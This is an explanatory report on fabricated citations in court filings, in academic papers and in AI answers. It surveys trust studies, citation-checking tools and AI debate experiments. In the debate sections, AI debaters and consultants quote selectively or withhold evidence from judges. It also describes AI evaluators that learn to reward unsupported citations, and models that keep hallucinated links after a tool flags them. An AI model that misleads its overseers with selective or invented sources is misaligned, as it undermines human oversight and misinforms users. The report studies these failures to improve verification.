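The Flycatcher fee ruling gives an unusually precise idea of the cost of exposing fake cases. The lawyer who exposed them asked for $43,086.59, and the judge cut the fees, but not the expenses, by 10 percent, awarding $38,877.59. That implies requested fees of about $42,090, or about 73 hours at $575 an hour, including time spent on the fee request.

The judge rejected the argument that the investigation was unnecessary. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report the other side's bad citations, and that the investigation had saved the court time. In Jordan, the money also went to the opponents. Bloomberg Government reports a combined $59,500, while Mondaq reports $50,000 from the firm and $10,000 from the lawyer.

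Such payments give opponents a reason to check citations even when exposing a fake wouldn't decide the case. But they aren't routine. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and some of those sums were fines rather than payments to opponents. In Mercante v. Tarzia, the judge found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction, as Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains. An opponent can easily spend more on finding a fake than it recovers.

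### When the other side doesn't check

The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute over a Labrador named Kyra. Munoz, who had the dog, got an article about pet custody from a friend and passed it to her lawyer. The article cited a 1984 case, Marriage of Twigg, that does not exist. The lawyer cited Twigg in a filing, along with a real case that was unrelated to pets and listed under the wrong year.

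The lawyer for Munoz's former partner, Torres Campos, had good reason to check the two citations, because they were used against his client, but he didn't mention the problem in his reply. He then drafted the court's order with both citations in it, and the judge signed it. He didn't object that the cases were invented until the appeal, where Munoz's lawyer insisted that Twigg was a "valid, published precedent" and added three more false citations.

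The appeals court fined the lawyer $5,000 but left her client's victory in place, because the other side had also failed to check the citations. The other side had failed to do so despite having a motive to check and access to a law library.

In a Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides for citing nonexistent cases. Judges have also issued orders with invented citations. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge blamed a clerk's use of AI.

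### What an opponent can and cannot be expected to catch

Opponents are better at catching invented cases than misdescribed ones. A legal citation usually gives the exact volume and page, so someone with Westlaw can quickly check that the case exists. To check whether it supports the claim, they have to read it, and an opponent with 60 citations to answer may read only those that seem to matter. In Jordan, the opponents found the 14 misdescriptions after an invented case had made them suspicious. They would not have had that warning if the brief had misdescribed only real cases.

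People who represent themselves often can't afford to check citations on Westlaw or Lexis. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free but incomplete. It returned no result for 132 correct citations from real briefs in the researchers' test material, so a failed search there doesn't prove that a case is fake. Canada has a free database covering all its courts, and one tribunal there remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search".

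Some lawyers have kept filing fabricated citations even under court scrutiny. The lawyer in Flycatcher did so while the judge was already watching him, and Gorenstein found that the lawyer in Jimenez-Fogarty filed two more briefs with false citations after he had ordered her to explain the first ones. In Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier, a New York case with 23 fabricated authorities in five filings, the lawyer argued that 90 percent of his citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that the court was unimpressed because many of the fabricated citations came after he had received notice.

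Most of these lawyers seem to have been careless at first and evasive afterwards. The cases are therefore little guide to how someone would act if they set out to deceive and knew that the other side would check. Such a person would have good reason to overstate what real cases support rather than invent new ones.

Once someone disputes a citation in court, the judge can look it up, and so doesn't have to take either lawyer's word for whether Twigg exists. A judge in an AI debate who can't open the sources can't do this. A fake citation also doesn't prove that the argument it supports is wrong. The Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion but still granted part of it, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite such errors "because they were right on the merits".

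## Do readers and reviewers notice bad citations?

Readers and reviewers mostly don't notice bad citations, because few people open the sources. In experiments, people trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, and a broken or irrelevant link reduces that trust only a little. Expert reviewers have also passed papers with references to works that don't exist, including one whose listed author was "Firstname Lastname".

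### The same answer with and without links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect trust when the wording of an answer stays the same. In March and April 2024, they had 4,927 American adults rate Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw them without. The other groups saw different designs, such as the same text presented as an ordinary search result.

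Participants used 7-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. References raised the trust score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points.

In the main analysis, the probability of getting effects this large by chance is less than one in 1,000, but that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from different people. When Li and Aral repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random, effects this large appeared 3 percent of the time for trust and 4.4 percent of the time for sharing. The effects are probably real, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks in the main analysis.

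To test whether people notice bad references, the researchers altered seven of the nine answers, replacing one link with a broken one in five answers and with a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw three altered answers. Trust in these was 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". But the other links in each altered answer still worked, so the experiment didn't test answers in which every link was bad. The margin of error is also wide enough that one bad link could cancel about half of the gain in trust.

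The other two answers already contained errors. The one on how governments fight inflation recommended more spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly raised trust in this answer, though they had no significant effect on trust in six of the nine answers.

People given references spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more mouse clicks on each question. The count includes clicks on the rating buttons, so it doesn't show how many links they opened. If all the extra clicks were on links, they opened about one for every three answers. They spent the most time on the first question, but those who got a bad link there trusted the answer no less.

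### Citations picked at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Software cut each answer to three sentences, searched Google for related pages and added zero, one or five of them as numbered citations. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 saw pages found for other people's questions.

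On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain from random citations was 0.27 points smaller, at about 0.13. According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but a gain of 0.13 is too small to distinguish from chance with about 870 ratings. The paper directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the average for answers without citations, and this difference wasn't significant either.

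The lower trust in answers with random citations also probably didn't come from people noticing that the citations were random. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 percent. When they checked an answer with random citations, their trust rating was about 0.7 points below the average for answers with relevant citations. If only a tenth of answers lost that much, the average would fall by about 0.07 points, but the observed gap was 0.27. Most of the gap probably came from chance differences between the two groups of people, or between the questions they asked.

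Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues think people check when they are already suspicious, but a bad source could also have made them suspicious. Those who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

### Which answer do people prefer?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from the public instead of trust ratings. From March to May 2025, visitors to a website asked questions, compared answers from two anonymous models with search, and could vote for the better one. The study gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

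To estimate the effect of citations, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from head-to-head results. In simplified form, for answers from models A and B,

probability that a user prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *βd*))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' overall strengths, *d* is A's lead in citations on a standardized scale, and *β* is the weight that voters seem to give to that lead. The estimate of *β* was 0.209. If two models are otherwise equally strong, a one-unit lead in citations therefore raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent.

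Miroyan and colleagues had a language model label the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Voters seemed to reward supporting and irrelevant citations about equally (weights of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the preference. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of both kinds. Some of the "irrelevant" citations supported all but a small part of the claim, and few voters could have noticed the gap without reading the cited page. But these voters saw the citations before voting, unlike the raters in Liu and colleagues' audit, who scored usefulness from the text alone.

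AI evaluators, which are language models that score or rank answers, may have a similar preference. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training such evaluators on the votes they collected. An evaluator that learned to predict these votes would probably learn to favor answers with citations, whether or not the sources supported them. If it couldn't open the sources, it couldn't correct this. When Miroyan and colleagues entered a model with search into a general chat comparison, they turned off its inline citations to avoid biasing the votes.

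### How often do people open the sources?

The best evidence on everyday behavior comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025), which used an app to record the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked on one of its cited sources in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one.

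Pew reran the searches in April to see what the pages contained, so some people may originally have seen a different summary. It also counted only the first three sources in each summary. That probably missed few clicks, because Google's desktop page showed at most three sources unless the user asked for more, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

Google also shows summaries more often for questions than for other searches, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference in clicks. Search Engine Land reports newer data from the research company SparkToro, for January to April 2026, in which click-through rates were nearly 60 percent lower when an AI Overview appeared. These rates cover clicks in general, not just clicks on cited sources.

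People report opening sources more often than the 1 percent figure might suggest. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study by the publishers' association AOP, whose members lose traffic when people don't click.

The two figures needn't conflict, because the survey counted people and Pew counted visits. In Pew's data, the 58 percent of participants who saw at least one summary averaged about 24 searches with a summary that month. If they had a 1 percent chance of clicking on a source each time, about 21 percent would do so at least once (1 − 0.99²⁴).

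People who use AI for research may click more often. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the AI research assistant Asta, users clicked on a link in at least 15 percent of the reports from its paper-finding tool. For its question-answering tool, the average click-through rate was 5.5 percent on reports that an automatic grader rated as high quality and 3.8 percent on those it rated as low. This suggests that many people click because a report interests them rather than because they doubt it, so low-quality reports may be checked less.

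### A hundred invented references at NeurIPS

Papers with fabricated citations can pass expert review. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. Its software flagged references that it couldn't match to a real work. Its staff then checked those references and listed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, or about 1 percent of those scanned.

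Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | Citations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: no detail matches a real work | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial corruption: real and false details mixed | 27 | Nine real co-authors with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Hijacked identifier: the code or link belongs to a different paper | 4 | A paper whose archive number opens another group's work |
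| Placeholder: unfinished text | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title: fits the field but doesn't exist | 1 | A title close to the real work of an author named Nanda |

Ansari also gave every citation a second category, usually "plausible title" (63) or "hijacked identifier" (29). This partly explains why every citation combined at least two faults, which the paper presents as a critical finding. The categories also overlap. A total fabrication is supposed to have no real details, but Ansari puts one citation in that group even though its archive number leads to a real paper.

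Ansari classified the citations alone, using GPTZero's notes about them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in showing that reviewers miss fake references, and Ansari recommends that conferences require automated checks, with GPTZero's tool as one option. An outside group should confirm the list, especially because GPTZero's software raised so many false alarms in Shi and colleagues' manuscript test. Some examples are hard to dispute, though, such as a reference that lists its author as "Firstname Lastname".

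### Why did the reviewers miss them?

Ansari suggests that busy reviewers rely on three quick checks, and that a mixture of real and false details can pass all of them:

- **Does the title suit the field?** Invented titles usually do.
- **Does the link work?** A hijacked identifier opens a real paper, which looks like confirmation unless the reviewer compares the title and authors.
- **Are the names familiar?** The nine co-authors in the table really did publish a paper together in 2020. Another citation gave the correct title of a real paper but left out two authors, added one and named the wrong conference.

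To rule out a fabricated reference, a reviewer would have to check that the title, authors, venue, year and identifier all belong to the same work, because each can be real on its own.

A web search can also mislead reviewers. One of the invented references, to a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, had already appeared in an early version of another group's paper. Ansari suspects that a model learned it from that paper during training, but an author could also have copied it by hand. Either way, a reviewer who searched for the title might have found it in the other paper's reference list and concluded that the work existed.

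This explains how a fake could survive a quick check, but Ansari had no record of what the reviewers did, so there is no evidence that they checked. Crude fakes get through too. Anyone can see without a database that "Firstname Lastname" is not an author, so the reviewers of that paper probably never read its reference list.

The scan also can't show what share of fabricated citations reviewers miss, because it covered only accepted papers. Reviewers may have caught others in papers that were then corrected or rejected. GPTZero also found more than 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for the 2026 ICLR conference. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10, but there is no count of how many of the fabricated citations reviewers spotted. To measure the rate, researchers would have to plant fake citations in papers and count how many of them reviewers report.

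### How much confidence does a citation add?

The three experiments used different scales, but their results can all be converted to an estimate of how often someone would respond more favorably to an answer with citations than to one without. This would be 50 percent if citations made no difference. Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, the estimate is about 52 percent for Li and Aral's experiment and 55 percent for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues'. For *Search Arena*, it is also about 55 percent for a one-unit lead in citations.

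So citations increase confidence only slightly on average. But these figures measure stated trust and preference, and someone who rates an answer slightly higher may not act differently. None of the three studies tested whether citations led people to accept a false answer, whereas debate experiments score judges on whether they reach the correct answer.

In the first two experiments, citations increased trust but could not have made the answers more accurate, because Li and Aral kept the wording the same and Ding and colleagues' software looked for sources after ChatGPT had answered. Trusting cited answers more could still be reasonable if they were usually more accurate, but there is little evidence that they are.

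*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its responses, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7 percent, and the third-highest accuracy, 93.7 percent. Citation rate and accuracy were weakly correlated (0.31), though six chatbots are too few to rule out a stronger relationship. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that AI Overviews on health questions were about equally accurate with and without sources.

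## Which checks catch bad citations, and what do they miss?

Software can easily find most citations to pages and works that don't exist. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes a language model or a person, and both make many mistakes. None of these checks shows whether the model actually used the source.

### Does the link open?

The cheapest check needs only a web address. Rao and colleagues released a tool for this called urlhealth, which is 83 lines of code and uses no language model. It requests the page and sorts the address by the response:

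- **Live:** the page opens.
- **Dead:** the site returns a "not found" error, but the Wayback Machine has a copy, so the link is stale.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the site returns a "not found" error, and the archive has no copy.
- **Unknown:** anything else happens, such as a refusal, a server error or a failed connection.

The researchers then gave the tool to three models, which answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could check and replace their own links over several rounds.

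| Model | Non-resolving links without the tool | With the tool | Links still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |

All three models ended below 1 percent, but the real rates are probably higher. For GPT-5.1, the paper also reports 0.6 percent dead and 1.8 percent likely hallucinated links, so the 0.6 percent in the table may leave out the hallucinated ones. Some undecided links are dead too. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 undecided links from answers written without the tool, and 11 percent were dead. If the same share holds for answers written with the tool, 3 to 5 percent of GPT-5.1's links were still bad.

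The claimed 26-fold improvement for GPT-5.1 depends on a starting rate of 16.0 percent, nearly twice the 8.5 percent in the same paper's main study, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The starting rate should have been lower than the main study's, because urlhealth counts only "not found" errors and the main study counted most other errors as well. Claude's rate did fall, from 9.4 to 4.9 percent. Leaving out Reddit links, which the main study counted as live, raises GPT-5.1's main-study rate only to 10.4 percent. The main study took its links from search records. If the experiment took them from the written answers, they could include more that the model had made up, but the researchers don't specify this.

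A model also has to act on the tool's results. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of links were not live, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Software that deleted flagged links would avoid this problem but would leave some claims without a source.

A link check can't detect when a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, this problem was far more common than dead links.

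### Do the details match a real work?

A record check searches scholarly databases for an entry that matches a reference's title, authors, year and identifier. It can catch an invented paper, or a real paper listed with the wrong authors or a link to another work. It doesn't test whether the paper supports the claim, and it can wrongly flag a real but obscure work that is missing from the databases.

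Simple lookups cost very little. Using a language model to search for a reference and compare its details costs more, but more expensive models aren't necessarily better. According to *CiteAudit*, most existing models had trouble catching fake references without also rejecting real ones. The researchers' own system was the most accurate on artificial fakes. It used much cheaper models than several of its commercial competitors, though it was neither the fastest nor the cheapest system.

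### Are the quoted words really there?

Quotation matching searches the source for the exact words a model claims to quote. It catches invented and altered quotations and doesn't require a language model.

Some interfaces make this check unnecessary because the model never generates the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes one that splits a developer's documents into sentences. Claude writes its answer and marks which sentences each part relies on. Software then converts those marks into a document number and a start and end position, and copies out the text between them.

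In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the citation points to characters 0 to 20 and includes the first sentence. Citations to PDFs give page numbers instead. *DocumentCharLocation*, part of the Amazon Bedrock documentation, also describes a pointer to character positions.

Anthropic says its citations feature won't cite a document or location that the developer didn't supply, which rules out invented sources. In May 2026, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", a phrase that is not in the current documentation. Anthropic also warns there that when developers use the feature to extract data, some fields may come back without a citation.

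Anthropic's launch announcement quotes a customer, the financial software company Endex, which claims that source hallucinations and formatting issues fell from 10 percent to zero. The testimonial has no published method and combines the two problems in one figure.

A valid pointer proves only that the words are in the document. Suppose that Okafor and Lind's report on velorin, the fictitious asthma tablet, contained this passage: "Velorin also prevents deaths from asthma. That was the manufacturer's claim when we began, but we did not collect data on deaths." A citation to the first sentence would point to the exact words but completely mislead readers. Highlighting that sentence saves readers from searching a long report, but it also makes them less likely to read the sentence after it.

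### Does the source support the claim?

Automatic graders can run this entailment check. A grader can be a general model or a dedicated verifier, which is a model trained specifically for this task.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck, a small dedicated verifier, with 12 general models on claims from 14 existing test collections. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in the prompt, scored highest among the general models. Scores are macro-F1, on which random guessing would get about 50.

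| Claims | MiniCheck | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 88.7 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Claims that combine several facts (Hover) | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| Claims about complex material, such as financial tables (CoverBench) | 59.3 | 75.1 |

MiniCheck scored close to o1 on scientific claims but well below it on claims that required combining facts. Training on such claims seems to partly fix this weakness. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 artificial claims of this kind to another small verifier's training data, its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

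These scores are probably higher than the same models would get on ordinary reports. The researchers first removed about 45 percent of the examples, mostly because the claims were too vague to verify. They found that 117 of the remaining 1,749 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine models.

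*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on deliberately difficult material. The researchers planted factual errors and unsuitable sources in a long report, which gave them 624 pairs of claims and citations, of which only 115 had real support. One claim, for example, described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a mathematics textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

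The graders did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of error. The error rates below are calculated from the number of supported pairs and the paper's F1 scores and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance).

| Grader | Relative cost | Unsupported citations wrongly passed | Supported citations wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 10% | 19% |
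| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 2% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 3% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 3% | 32% |

A strict grader raises many false alarms when most citations are good. If 900 of 1,000 citations had support, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 97 of the 100 bad ones, but also about 290 good ones. Its error rates might be lower on ordinary material, but they might also be higher than measured here, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini were among the six models that drafted the correct answers, which a person then reviewed.

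Graders often reject good citations because they apply too strict a standard or never see the supporting passage. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which one of five graders did not accept a claim that its source supported. In 55 percent, the grader was stricter than the definition of support intended. In another 36 percent, the search for relevant passages had missed the one that supported the claim. Paywalls cause a similar problem. Rao and colleagues cite a study of scientific citations in which accuracy was nearly perfect for papers the checker could open but 66 to 80 percent for paywalled ones.

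A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish a slight exaggeration from a complete invention. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) sorts citations into accurate ones, minor errors (the claim overgeneralizes or overstates a real finding) and major errors (the source contradicts the claim). This scheme catches some overstatement, but it checks only one cited paper at a time.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) proposes a way to use an imperfect grader. The grader gives each citation a score instead of a verdict, and the user chooses what share of unsupported citations it may miss, for example 10 percent. Software then uses human-labeled citations to set a cut-off score that should catch at least 90 percent of the unsupported ones. Such guarantees hold only if new citations resemble the labeled ones. They also don't limit false alarms, since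 a poor grader can catch 90 percent by flagging nearly every citation.

### What does it cost to have a person check?

Seo and colleagues had people recheck 344 examples where a model had disagreed with the original label. Each example took about four minutes, even with the source document supplied, and the two people assigned to it initially agreed only 52.4 percent of the time. Ordinary claims should be easier to check than these disputed ones. At four minutes each, checking the 113 links in a typical report from Gemini's 2025 deep research agent would take about seven and a half hours.

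Checking whether a claim is true can take much longer, because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single claim in a research report can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds.

Researchers had PhD-level specialists check reports in their own fields, and included some test claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists got only 60.8 percent of the test claims right. Four-fifths of these claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80 percent if any rejection counted as correct. Under that scoring, the specialists must have accepted at least 24 percent of the false claims.

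The specialists did much better when they had evidence to review. Over four rounds, AI agents challenged existing verdicts and gave their reasons, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but the result suggests that experts' time is better used settling documented disagreements than checking every claim from scratch.

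### Should a model cite while it writes or afterwards?

Developers can also try to prevent bad citations by changing when the model adds them. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations during writing with adding them to a finished draft. Almost all the methods used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The fairest comparison is between the two basic methods with retrieval. In the table, correctness combines citation precision and recall, both measured against a list of known correct sources. Coverage is the share of those sources that appear in the answer.

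| Test collection | While writing: correctness, coverage | Afterwards: correctness, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32%, 34% | 34%, 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17%, 58% | 9%, 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28%, 80% | 27%, 81% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77%, 70% | 67%, 75% |

Adding citations after writing an answer gave higher coverage than adding them during writing on all four collections, but lower correctness on three. Across all the methods, human raters found every claim properly supported in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. They also found citations to sources outside the reference collection in 37 and 41 percent of these answers, respectively.

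Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written in high-stakes work, but their evidence is weak. They define coverage almost exactly as they define recall, yet the two figures for the same answers can differ by more than 30 points. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards scored 88 percent for correctness without retrieval and only 34 percent with it. That looks like an error, and it contradicts their conclusion that retrieval consistently helps.

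Searching for sources afterwards also can't show where a sentence came from, and the search may miss evidence against it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another way of adding citations afterwards, tracing sources through the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. This might reveal more about which documents the model used, but it requires extra computation and access to those signals.

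### Which check covers which test?

The last two rows of the table cover methods from earlier sections. SmoothScore compares a conclusion with all the documents a report cites, and the planting test changes a document to see whether the model's citations change.

| Check | Does the source exist? | Is it the right source? | Does it support the claim? | Is the conclusion too strong? | Did the model use it? |
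|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link check | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Record check | Mostly | Yes, for the reference details | No | No | No |
| Quotation match or source pointer | Yes, for supplied documents | Partly | Only that the words are there | No | No |
| Entailment check | Only if it can get the text | Partly | Mostly | Partly, one source at a time | No |
| Expert reading | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but slowly | Yes, if they read all the sources | No |
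| SmoothScore | No | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Planting test | No | No | No | No | Partly |

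## How have AI debate experiments handled quotations and sources?

AI debate experiments differ in what debaters may cite and whether anyone checks it. In the best-known ones, debaters quote from a single story, and the judge can see which quotations match the text word for word. In others, debaters argue without sources or cite web pages that nobody checks against their claims. A judge who does well with confirmed quotations may do much worse with unchecked citations, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

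### Quoting a story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debaters' arguments, but not the story. General knowledge was almost no help with questions about fiction, so the judge depended on what the debaters chose to show.

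In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The debate website highlighted these quotations in yellow to show the judge that they were word for word, and listed them in story order. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most 500 characters, or 1.8 percent, of a typical story.

The judge could ask for more rounds, but each one cost points:

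judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the debate. For a judge who already gives the correct answer 80 percent, another round pays off only if it raises that to about 83 percent. Without this cost, debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether a judge can manage with excerpts.

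Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of debates. They chose it in 74 percent of consultancies, where one person argued for an answer that was right half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

### How the quotation check works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from the same collection but used AI models as debaters. They also automated the check on quotations, with the same kind of matching that some citation tools use:

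1. The debater puts tags around the words it is quoting.
2. Software strips the punctuation from both the quotation and the story and converts them to lower case.
3. If the quotation matches a continuous stretch of the story, the software labels it verified. Otherwise, the label is unverified.
4. The judge sees the label, along with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

A debater can avoid the check by leaving out the tags, but then the quotation has no label and counts as unverified.

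In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. After the software had labeled the quotations, a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive version. This probably favored arguments with verified quotations, and debaters did use more verified quotations when the researchers selected arguments this way.

| What the judge had | AI judge correct | Human judges correct |
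|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (expected) |

The 89 percent figure comes from an earlier group of readers. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expected people to score at least that high on them. For the AI judge, debate closed about 60 percent of the accuracy gap between seeing only the question and reading the story.

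Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where no opponent could rebut a persuasive argument for the wrong side.

### What a verified quotation leaves open

Two of the tests of a citation, whether the source exists and whether it is the right one, are settled before the judge starts. There is only one source, everyone knows which story it is, and invented words don't get the label. (The protection isn't perfect with AI judges, which sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.)

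The label doesn't show that a quotation is fair. One of Khan and colleagues' sample arguments, about whether the narrator Corrigan sees a man called Gorb as a hero, includes Corrigan's line "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." An opponent could quote only the words from "I could appreciate" onwards. The software would verify them, even though they leave out that Corrigan wasn't convinced.

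The software ignores punctuation, so it would also verify a character's question quoted as a statement. It doesn't identify the speaker either, so a debater could present a character's lie as a fact of the story. A quotation with words missing from the middle would fail the check, but a debater can start and stop a quotation anywhere.

In a debate, the opponent has the same story and can supply words that a quotation leaves out. This often works, but not always. Human judges in the main test got 161 of 953 decisions wrong, with an error rate of 12 percent in debates and 22 percent in consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why, and sometimes found more than one cause for the same mistake.

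| Cause | Share of wrong decisions in debates | Share of wrong decisions in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose its quotations poorly | 67% | 13% |
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | – | 74% |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The side with the correct answer didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
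| The side with the correct answer used unverified quotations | 0% | 3% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when a consultant offered none, they couldn't tell whether there was none or the consultant was hiding it. In debates, the opponent could have quoted the decisive passage but often overlooked it.

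The human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had similar trouble. In 46 percent of the wrong decisions in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence from the judge in 52 percent of the wrong decisions. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had also stopped too early, either after one round or just after switching answers, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

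Selective quotation is therefore the main citation problem left once software has confirmed the quoted words, and an opponent reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The opponent's job was fairly easy in this experiment, because the typical story is only about 7,000 tokens long and the debater had the full text. In an argument about published research, the missing evidence could be in any of thousands of papers. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their result would extend to such arguments.

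Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters can use only quotations or only their own words. The AI judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. Letting debaters use their own words evidently helps the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, this side could make up a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

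### Web sources that nobody checked

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two GPT-4o debaters argued over whether a claim was true, citing web sources that the researchers supplied. The judges were people with either mainstream or skeptical views about the pandemic. They saw the debaters' arguments but had no access to the sources.

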